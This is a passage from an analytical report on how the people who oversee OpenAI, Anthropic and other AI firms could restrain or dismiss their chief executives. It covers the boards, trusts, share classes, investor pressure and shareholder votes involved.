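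California law does little to fill this gap. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Breaking that framework can lead to penalties under California law, but Not For Private Gain says it largely covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still describes as the foundation of its approach, also covers internal use. So for internal use, much depends on whether the committee holds the company to its own rules.

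The committee's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had dedicated staff for overseeing the company, although it had hired people to work on grants. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The specialists may still work at OpenAI, but the committee no longer has one obvious team to question about those risks.

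The foundation could do much better than this without new powers. The company must already give it, free of charge, the staff, models and research access it reasonably needs for its mission, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the foundation could use these resources to raise its chance of being informed. Borrowed staff would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee would be wise to also hire a few technical people of its own.

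### How independent the directors are

At the restructuring, Altman and every other foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties to each, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

The overlap has the advantage that the foundation's directors hear what the company's directors hear. A fully separate board would be more independent but could easily know less. Kolter's position is an attempt to combine independence with access to information. He has no vote on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive all the information its members regularly get, plus any other safety information they receive.

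In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the financial company BNY, to both its own board and the company's. Not For Private Gain notes that both men run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides whether a customer relationship like this compromises a director's judgment. Vince does have experience in a job that involves restraining colleagues, as a former chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs.

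Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 did more for the foundation's independence. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined the foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee, and the foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Delaware had required at least two directors to serve only on the foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano became the second a few weeks before that deadline. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, where NFP means the nonprofit. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer does not qualify, though the more natural reading is that the clause is meant to secure a second separate director, whoever that is.

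Christiano seems unlikely to approve releases just to be agreeable. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's own decisions do not yet meet that standard because they are unpublished.

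Christiano cannot halt a model without persuading some of the committee's other members. The committee had four members when Kolter described its work to the Associated Press, in an interview quoted by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. The appointment also limits Christiano's work as an adviser to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. He now has to recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

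### Aprill's and Fried's assessments

Aprill thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but she worries that directors who serve on both boards will not want to use their ample legal power. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker.

Fried has almost the opposite concern. He told Gioino that the foundation's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", because investors still cannot remove them for harming the company. He concedes that the current directors are unlikely to do anything drastic, but thinks a structure has to work for decades, under successors who may be less agreeable.

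They could both be right, because Aprill is talking about the people now in charge and Fried about what the rules would allow their successors to do. Aprill's concern is more urgent for anyone worried about the chief executive. Altman had a large say in choosing the current board, and directors who owe their seats partly to him would probably find it harder to overrule him. Gioino's article oversimplifies by saying he selected the board himself, since he negotiated the first members with the directors who had dismissed him.

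### Whether the new structure would hold

If the board dismissed Altman now, it could face much the same revolt as in 2023. Under the 2025 restructuring deal, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI achieves AGI, according to Fortune (2025), so it might again be able to offer departing staff a place to continue their work. The 2023 dismissal also came just before a share sale, and OpenAI is now preparing for a much bigger one.

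The timing of OpenAI's stock-market listing has changed several times. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff in August 2026 that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing work on safety and alignment, according to *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026). By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

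Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Weak demand makes that more likely, although OpenAI's heavy losses could explain the weak demand just as well as the structure could. California's memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, so investors and staff would need an elected official's agreement to end it, whereas in 2023 they only had to persuade a few directors.

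To get one model approved, though, they would only need to persuade the committee, not change the agreement. The pressure on the committee would be greatest just before the listing. The foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, so a halt that cut the company's value by 5 per cent would cost the foundation about $10 billion that it could otherwise have spent on charity. The committee's members are not allowed to weigh stockholders' losses in a safety decision, but they would know how much the foundation stood to lose.

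## Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic separates the people who guard its mission from its managers more thoroughly than OpenAI does. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust own none of its shares and do not sit on its board, but they choose four of its seven directors. But when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its seven founders a majority of the votes on most other matters. How far the trust can restrain Dario Amodei, one of the founders, depends partly on how much power the founders have over the trust.

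### The trust's terms

The trust's power to elect directors grew in stages after 2023. Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board by September 2027, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor. The trust reached that majority early, on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis.

That majority lasted only until May, when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned, leaving three directors from the trust and three elected by other stockholders. The seat was still empty on 7 October, according to the pseudonymous loops (2026), who examined the charter in force before the listing in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

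The trust has seats for five trustees. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), terms last one year and can be renewed without limit. If the trustees also decide on renewals, a majority could drop a colleague who has stopped doing the work, but it could just as easily drop the one trustee who keeps asking awkward questions.

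Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such important decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. By 2026 the trustees had been choosing their own successors for some time, but each new trustee was still chosen by people the founders had helped pick, or by those people's successors.

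Anthropic's trustees are likely to be better informed than OpenAI's directors were in 2023. They receive regular safety briefings, can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, and approve the choice of reviewers. The outside reviews are probably more valuable than the briefings, because the briefings come from the managers the trustees are supposed to check.

Under the pre-listing charter, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain major steps. Loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees would then have time to ask their directors to intervene. Neither example would cover a chief executive who quietly used an unreleased model inside the company. The trustees would have to hear about that from a briefing, a reviewer or an employee.

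Anthropic's trust agreement let the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough, enforce the trust's terms. Management and investors might well act against trustees who exceeded their powers, but they have much less reason to sue trustees for being too passive.

Anthropic expected to make most changes to the trust with the trustees' agreement, and kept the stockholders' failsafe for the exceptions.

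### The objection that the trust was powerless

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that assessed AI labs' safety practices, argued that the failsafe might make the trust powerless. Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority. If the required supermajority was small, a few large investors could cancel any decision they disliked, and trustees who knew this would avoid such decisions. Amazon and Google were the obvious concern because they owned so much of the company. Stein-Perlman said Anthropic had not shown that the trust had power, though he did not claim to know that it had none.

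Others in the debate described how an activist investor might exploit a low threshold by buying enough shares to override the trust, installing managers who put profit first, and selling when the share price rose. One suggested remedy was to weight votes by the square root of each holding. An investor with a million shares would then have 1,000 votes, while 100 employees with 10,000 shares each, also a million in total, would have 10,000 votes between them. But a large investor could avoid this limit by splitting its shares among many accounts, unless Anthropic could detect the split.

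Critics had wondered whether the stockholders' right to enforce the trust was a second, hidden way to overrule it. The reply was that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules. That seems right, because enforcing a trust means holding trustees to its terms, while the failsafe lets stockholders change those terms.

Reports before the listing put the required supermajority at 85 per cent. If that is correct, holders of a little over 15 per cent could protect the trust by withholding their support. The trust then had substantial protection against outside investors, as long as the founders and employees supported it. It was more exposed if it was trying to restrain the founders themselves, because they would be voting with the investors.

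Loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that would let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's special stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes of stock. So any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Loops also noticed references to a private "Voting Agreement" that the trust had apparently joined, and which might require it to choose directors in particular ways.

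The trust was still operating under undisclosed terms on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy was therefore still fair more than two years after he made it, although there was by then much less reason to think investors could easily defeat the trust.

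### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary filing for the share sale, set out five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
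| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote decides most matters that come before stockholders, including who fills the three board seats the trust does not control. Class F has enough votes to decide it alone. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns Class A investors in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent.

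Amazon and Google, the two investors who worried Stein-Perlman most, have no general vote. Zinner reports that both hold Class N shares. After the sale, but before the underwriters bought extra shares, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent. If either sells to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares generally become Class A and gain votes, but the buyer would share the 49.9 per cent with every other Class A holder.

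Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq's rules treat the company as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. The trust's power to elect directors, which was meant to make the board more independent of management, has therefore allowed a manager onto the committee that is told about new trustees in advance.

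### The founders' single share

A majority of Anthropic's seven founders decides how to vote Class F, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Dario Amodei and his sister have two of the seven votes, so they need two more from the other five founders: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dario Amodei therefore cannot decide the vote alone, whereas a founder who holds most of a company's votes can.

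If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 60 per cent of the Class A votes are in favour. Class F then also splits 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Public investors therefore have almost no say unless the founders fail to reach a majority of four.

Four of Anthropic's seven founders can control the general vote while owning very little of the company. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, which implies that four of them own between 5 and 6 per cent of Anthropic. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and each could give away 98 per cent and still have a say over Class F. At that point, four founders would together own roughly 0.1 per cent of the company and cast 50.1 per cent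 of the votes.

Supporters of founder control can reasonably reply that founders who have given away their shares gain less from a profitable but reckless release. However, such founders also lose less money if they run the company badly. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Amodei's stake at about 2 per cent before the listing, one of the smallest for any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. Without Class F, investors could have outvoted him unusually easily.

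Founders can lose their place in the group by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Class F lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the group. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms in three sets, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

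### Whether investors can still overrule the trust

The listing almost certainly ended the investors' ability to override the trust on their own, if the override depends on the general vote. An override needs 85 per cent, and Class A shares carry only 49.9 per cent. The founders, with the other 50.1 per cent, would need about 70 per cent of the Class A votes to reach the threshold. Each group could therefore block the other, though investors would need more than 30 per cent of Class A votes to do so.

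This arithmetic would be wrong if the trust agreement measures the supermajority differently, for example by counting economic ownership or by leaving out Class F. If it counts economic ownership, Amazon and Google would together hold 28 per cent despite having no votes, enough to block an override that needs 85 per cent. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the agreement's current terms.

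The route Mowshowitz describes, through the founders and employees together, does not involve outside investors. If it has replaced the old failsafe, Fried and Reiter's case for an investor veto no longer fits Anthropic well. Founders and employees have money at stake, but they also work for the company the guardians oversee, and one of the founders runs it.

### Dismissing the chief executive, step by step

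If the trustees concluded that Amodei had repeatedly misled them about safety tests and wanted him dismissed, they could not do it themselves. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, who could then try to win a vote of the whole board.

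Those directors do not have to obey the trustees. They owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, and may disagree with the trustees. But the trustees can generally remove a director they elected and choose another. The trust had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. If the trustees decide about directors by majority, as they do about new trustees, three of the four would have to agree to remove a director.

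An empty board seat could matter as much as a director who is reluctant to dismiss Amodei. The table below assumes that the trust's directors vote to dismiss him, except where one dissents, and that all other directors vote to keep him.

| Directors in office | If everyone votes | If Amodei abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Four from the trust and three others | 4–3, dismissed | 4–2, dismissed |
| Three from the trust and three others | 3–3, stays | 3–2, dismissed |
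| Three from the trust and two others | 3–2, dismissed | 3–1, dismissed |
| Four from the trust, one of whom dissents, and three others | 3–4, stays | 3–3, stays |

The second row shows the board's position in early October 2026. The charter then let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would obviously have a conflict here, but he would not need the tie-breaking vote, because a tied motion fails anyway. The outcome would instead depend on whether he could cast his ordinary vote. The tie-breaking rule could still help him in earlier votes where his conflict was less obvious, such as one on whether to hire outside investigators.

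The trustees' safest course would be to fill any empty seat before they acted. This could take a while, since they had left Kreps's seat empty for at least four months. Zinner also notes that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If that seat were the empty one, the trustees might need the approval of somebody who wanted Amodei to stay.

Secrecy would also be difficult if the trustees needed a fifth member to break a deadlock among themselves, because they would have to notify the committee on which Amodei's sister sits. They could not then keep their plans as quiet as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Four directors already in office, however, could act without warning anybody.

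If the trust's directors won the vote, Amodei would lose his job as chief executive but stay on the board. They could not remove him from the board because Class F and Class A stockholders elect him to his seat. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, removed Altman from the board when they dismissed him. Amodei would probably also keep his vote among the founders unless the dismissal counted as removal for cause or he left the company. His successor would report to a board that included Amodei, and would need the support of four founders to win any general stockholder vote that the founders chose to contest.

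### How founders and employees could respond

The founders could not simply vote out the directors who had dismissed Amodei, because only the trust normally elects and removes those four. They would need to overrule the trust, and the employees' Class E stock could then matter. Before the listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes the Class E stock in the filing as carrying a vote on specified protections.

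The nominating committee can reportedly refer some of the trust's decisions to the employees. If those decisions include appointing a director whom the trustees need for a 4–3 majority, Daniela Amodei would help decide whether that director had to face an employee vote. Even without persuading the trustees, the committee could delay the appointment while Dario Amodei campaigned among his employees.

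How much the founders and employees could achieve depends on what they can overrule. If they can only reject a particular director, they would have a useful protection against a bad appointment, but the trustees could keep proposing other people until the employees accepted one. If they can take away the trust's right to elect directors, they could replace all four and reinstate Amodei, so the trust would be in charge only while the founders or the employees wanted it to be.

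If the stronger version is right, Amodei would need the support of four founders, counting himself, and enough employees to win the Class E vote in order to reverse his dismissal. Anthropic's employees would then have a legal way to help reinstate him, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's staff did.

That would have some advantages over a threatened walkout. A vote would give the trustees time to publish their evidence, and employees who agree with them could back them without giving up their jobs. A secret ballot would also protect employees from retaliation. But they would still be judging the person who sets their pay and priorities, and many of them own shares whose value might depend on the result.

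Requiring both groups to agree also protects the trustees. A chief executive would fail if he had the employees' support but only three founders', or if every founder supported him but most employees did not. Even voting together, Amodei and his sister would need two of the other five founders. Those five may be a more important check on him than the public investors who own much more of the company.

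It is hard to say how independent the other five are. They are close colleagues at a company that Amodei runs, and some have known one another for more than a decade. But the seven founders left OpenAI together in 2020, so they have shown they will leave a lab when they disagree with its direction. They might judge Amodei less harshly than they judged OpenAI's leaders, since he left with them.

### The trustees and their record

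In October 2026 the trust's chair was Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who had also advised the US government on defence. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise the company wants in trustees, but none of the four is mainly known for work on AI safety.

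Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a serious weakness if the trustees have to decide whether a model's test results justify delaying its release, but it matters less if the problem is a dishonest chief executive. Bernanke does not need to understand neural networks to recognise that a manager has given him two incompatible accounts, and he has experience of making decisions that powerful people dislike.

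When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) emphasised the trustees' independence from management and investors. But Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that another trustee, the former California Supreme Court judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His move shows that a trustee can take a senior job from the managers he has been overseeing, though not that he was lenient as a trustee. Barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove the temptation to go easy on a future employer, with few drawbacks.

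Cuéllar's departure also left two of the five trustee positions empty until Stubbs joined in October. These vacancies and the gap on the board are a poor record for a body whose influence depends on having enough people in place. There may be good reasons for the vacancies, since few people know enough to oversee a frontier lab, have no financial interest in one and want the job. Loops suspects that Kreps resigned because of a conflict of interest, in which case leaving was proper. But a careful search for Kreps's replacement still left the trust without a majority while the company prepared for its listing.

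The trust's officials and Anthropic's managers often describe the trustees as advisers. When Cuéllar became a trustee, Shah said his background would be valuable "as we help Anthropic navigate" a world in which institutions adopt AI. Daniela Amodei said Bernanke's judgment would help the company respond better to AI's economic effects. Such advice can be useful, and a chief executive may take it more seriously from people who elect most of the board, but advising him is different from telling him to stop.

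The trust reportedly had a part in Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. If so, the trustees may have improved an important safety decision. But Anthropic later cited the restricted release to investors as evidence of its responsibility, and there is no public sign that Amodei wanted to release the model more widely. The episode therefore suggests that the trustees have some influence, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could overrule him.

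The trust's role in Anthropic's safety policy is also mainly advisory. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the tests and safeguards for increasingly capable models. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough. By October, according to Mowshowitz, its position was that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

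The trustees' right to be consulted let them argue against the looser policy but not block it. They may have agreed with it. A lab that pauses alone can fall behind less careful competitors, and trustees who wanted to protect the public could have accepted the policy for that reason. Or they may have objected privately and lost. The policy's final wording doesn't show which happened, so it is weak evidence either that the trust has failed or that it works out of public view.

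Private influence can be substantial. Ben & Jerry's directors say they saved a factory without any public dispute, and Anthropic's trustees may also have prevented decisions that never became public. Anthropic could help outsiders assess this by publishing, after a delay, how often the trustees asked for changes and how management responded. A record of requests that Amodei initially opposed would be especially informative.

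A proper test of the trust would be a decision that Amodei and most of the founders strongly wanted, such as releasing a profitable model before a rival did. The trust would pass if its directors voted the decision down and their vote stood after the founders and employees had had a chance to respond. No such test has yet happened in public. Until one does, the strongest evidence for the trust's power is its right to elect four directors, and the strongest evidence against it is Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees can overrule the trust.

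## Whether investors restrain chief executives or entrench them

The four ways investors can put pressure on a chief executive are voting, refusing to provide more money, selling their shares and going to court, but not all of them are available at every lab. Anthropic's outside investors cannot vote Amodei out while the founders agree to keep him, though they could still use the other three. Investors can also use their power to support a chief executive, as Microsoft did in 2023 when its offer of jobs helped to bring Altman back.

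### Uber and WeWork

In June 2017 Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, led an effort to remove Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber. Fortune (2017) reports that he persuaded four other large shareholders to back a letter asking Kalanick to resign. The letter cited a lawsuit over trade secrets and Uber's use of Greyball, a tool for deceiving officials who were trying to catch drivers breaking the law. The investors also complained that Uber had no qualified finance chief, according to Fortune (2019), which published the letter after a court unsealed it. Kalanick resigned on 20 June.

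The five investors had no right to dismiss Kalanick. They held roughly 40 per cent of the votes, and he had the right to fill three board seats. But Uber had lost about $2.8 billion in 2016 and would need more money, and a public fight with his largest backers would have put off new investors. Benchmark had also considered suing him for fraud. In its *Verified Complaint*, Benchmark says it held off because he promised in writing that two of the three seats would go to independent directors approved by nearly all the board.

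Kalanick lost the board seat that came with his job, but he immediately appointed himself to one of the three seats he controlled and joined the search for his successor, according to eWeek's *VC Firm Benchmark Capital Sues to Oust Kalanick From Uber’s Board*. Benchmark, which owned 13 per cent of Uber, sued him in August, alleging that he had concealed important information from investors when he created the seats in 2016. Three other shareholders then demanded that Benchmark drop the lawsuit and give up its own seat, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The dispute ended only when the Japanese group SoftBank bought a large stake in January 2018, at which point Uber abolished its shares with extra votes and Benchmark dropped the case.

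WeWork, which rented out shared offices, shows the power of cash more clearly, because its founder, Adam Neumann, had a majority of the votes and could have replaced the board. In January 2019 SoftBank invested at a valuation of $47 billion. WeWork filed to go public in August, but investors disliked its losses and Neumann's personal dealings with the company, and it postponed the listing in September. That left it without the money from the share sale and without a $6 billion bank loan that depended on the sale. Neumann resigned as chief executive on 24 September, voting for his own departure, and gave up most of his extra votes. In October, when WeWork was weeks from running out of money, SoftBank rescued it and offered Neumann a package worth up to about $1.7 billion.

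A founder in Neumann's position has a strong financial reason to leave. Suppose he owns 20 per cent of a company that would be worth $10 billion if he left and investors returned, but only $1 billion if he stayed and they did not. Staying would cost him $1.8 billion, however many votes he had. Investors could therefore put pressure on Neumann by withholding their money, without having to outvote him.

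Uber and WeWork were both losing money, and their founders' conduct had begun to threaten the value of investors' shares. Uber's investors also objected to lawbreaking. But Uber had used Greyball for years, and Benchmark, which had a seat on the board, said it had not known enough about what was going on. SoftBank had invested in WeWork at a $47 billion valuation only eight months before Neumann resigned. A lab's chief executive who risked other people's safety while making investors rich would be much less likely to face a demand from them to resign.

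### Who controls the votes

Investors have less leverage from refusing new money when a company earns plenty of its own, as Alphabet and Meta do. Shareholders there have to rely mainly on votes, and the founders hold most of them. Elon Musk also holds most of the votes at SpaceX, his rocket company, which bought his AI lab, xAI, on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

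| Company | Chief executive | Who controls the votes | Who could force the chief executive out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page (27.4%) and Sergey Brin (25.3%) | Page and Brin together, by replacing the board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg (about 61%) | Nobody, for long, against his wishes |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Musk (about 82%) | Only holders of Class B shares, most of which Musk owns |

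The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The Meta figure comes from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote.

Pichai is easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk because he does not control Alphabet's votes. Page and Brin could elect a new board to dismiss him, but neither could do it alone. If they disagreed, each would need about half of the remaining votes to win, so outside shareholders would decide the outcome. The founders' votes are a real check on Pichai, but no other shareholder can overrule Page and Brin while they agree.

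Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his votes to replace them. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. SpaceX's directors, who are responsible for xAI, have no right to dismiss Musk. Under the charter described in SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect 51 per cent of the directors.

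Musk could lose this protection if he sold enough Class B shares for another group to hold a majority of them. But founders can sometimes give shares away and keep the votes. Two agreements that Anthropic published with its filing give Amodei the permanent right to vote the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

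### How shareholders vote on AI

Shareholders can also put proposals to a company's annual meeting. These usually ask for a report or a change in how the board works, and directors often do not have to act on them even if a majority votes in favour. At Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026, the board opposed all ten shareholder proposals, and none passed. The table gives the results for the four that dealt explicitly with AI and for a proposal to give every share one vote.

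| Proposal at Alphabet | Votes for (millions) | Votes against (millions) | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 185 | 12,131 | 1.5% | 4.6% |
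| One share, one vote | 3,847 | 8,503 | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Alphabet does not publish results by class of share, so the estimates in the last column assume that all Class B shareholders, almost all of them insiders, voted with the board. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls this method conservative, but it gives the highest possible figure for outside support for shareholder proposals. If holders of 5 per cent of the Class B votes had stayed away, outside support would fall to about 87 per cent for equal voting and about 34 per cent for the report on AI data. Even at these lower figures, outside shareholders overwhelmingly supported equal voting, and most rejected each AI proposal.

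Meta's shareholders voted in much the same way. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post by the pseudonymous Mr. CorpGov, subtracts Zuckerberg's votes from the 2026 totals. Support for equal voting rises from 26.5 to 85.2 per cent, and support for a report on AI data rises from 10.2 to 32.9 per cent. A proposal on data protection and AI chatbots gets only 21.3 per cent even then. Without his own votes, Zuckerberg would still have been re-elected as a director with 79.4 per cent. Most outside shareholders therefore want the power to overrule him, but they show little sign of wanting to remove him.

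Founders' votes are not the main reason AI proposals fail. Amazon has no shares with extra votes, and its most popular AI proposal in 2026, on how data centres would affect its greenhouse gas targets, received 18.4 per cent. Glass Lewis calculates that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026. It thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. That is a fair reason to reject some of these proposals. The audit committee, for example, may already have too much to do. But none of the proposals that reached a vote would have given anyone the power to stop a dangerous release, so the results are weak evidence of how shareholders would vote on one that would.

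A proposal can influence a company without passing. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal about the audit committee. Shareholder pressure may have contributed to the new committee's creation, although the committee met only once that year.

Some proposals never reach a vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve from its ballot, and officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, agreed in only five cases. The commission stopped reviewing such requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals Amazon wanted to exclude that season went to a vote.

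SpaceX has made shareholder proposals nearly impossible. To make one, a shareholder must have held 3 per cent of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the price when the company listed, for six months, and must solicit support from holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold about 18 per cent of the votes, so anyone making a proposal would have to ask Musk to support it.

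### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

A single owner can restrain a lab's chief executive far more easily than scattered shareholders can. Google bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014, and the lab's founders spent years trying to regain some independence. They discussed turning DeepMind into a semi-independent company with its own oversight board. In January 2017 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, left a meeting with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, believing they had only details to settle. The next day David Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, told Hassabis that Pichai opposed the plan.

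The founders kept trying until 2021, when DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Slashdot. They had suggested the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that this made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind, according to The Verge Today.

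Google's refusal was reasonable from its shareholders' point of view, since it would have given up control of a lab it had paid for. The founders had sold DeepMind before securing the structure they wanted, which left them little to bargain with except the threat of leaving. Google could overrule Hassabis completely, but it used that power to keep the technology under its own control. An independent board might have restrained Hassabis less than Google did, while also limiting what Pichai could do with DeepMind's work.

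### Selling shares

Shareholders who dislike a chief executive can sell their shares. If enough of them do, the share price falls, which makes the chief executive poorer and new shares a more expensive way to raise money. A low price can also attract someone who would buy the company and replace its management, but a founder who holds most of the votes can block this. But if other investors think the company is worth as much as before, they will buy the shares and the price will hardly move.

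Many large investors cannot easily sell their shares. In May 2026 the heads of three big public pension systems in New York and California wrote to Musk about his plans for SpaceX (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026, *Letter to SpaceX re*). They objected to a chief executive whom nobody could dismiss without his own consent, and asked for equal votes, or for the extra votes to expire within seven years. Their funds had more than $1 trillion, much of it in index funds, which buy every company in a market index. They expected SpaceX to join the main indexes, after which they would own its shares whether they liked its governance or not.

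SpaceX kept its extra votes and its protection for Musk. On 12 June it completed a record $75 billion share sale, and the shares rose 19 per cent on their first day, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). The terms did Musk no visible harm, though investors may have disliked them and decided that the company was worth owning anyway.

Selling shares could promote safety if investors expected a reckless lab to lose money through lawsuits or new regulation. The share price would then fall before any harm was done. But shareholders would sell for the same reason if a careful chief executive delayed a profitable model, and they could see the delay much more easily than a risk inside the lab.

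### Going to court

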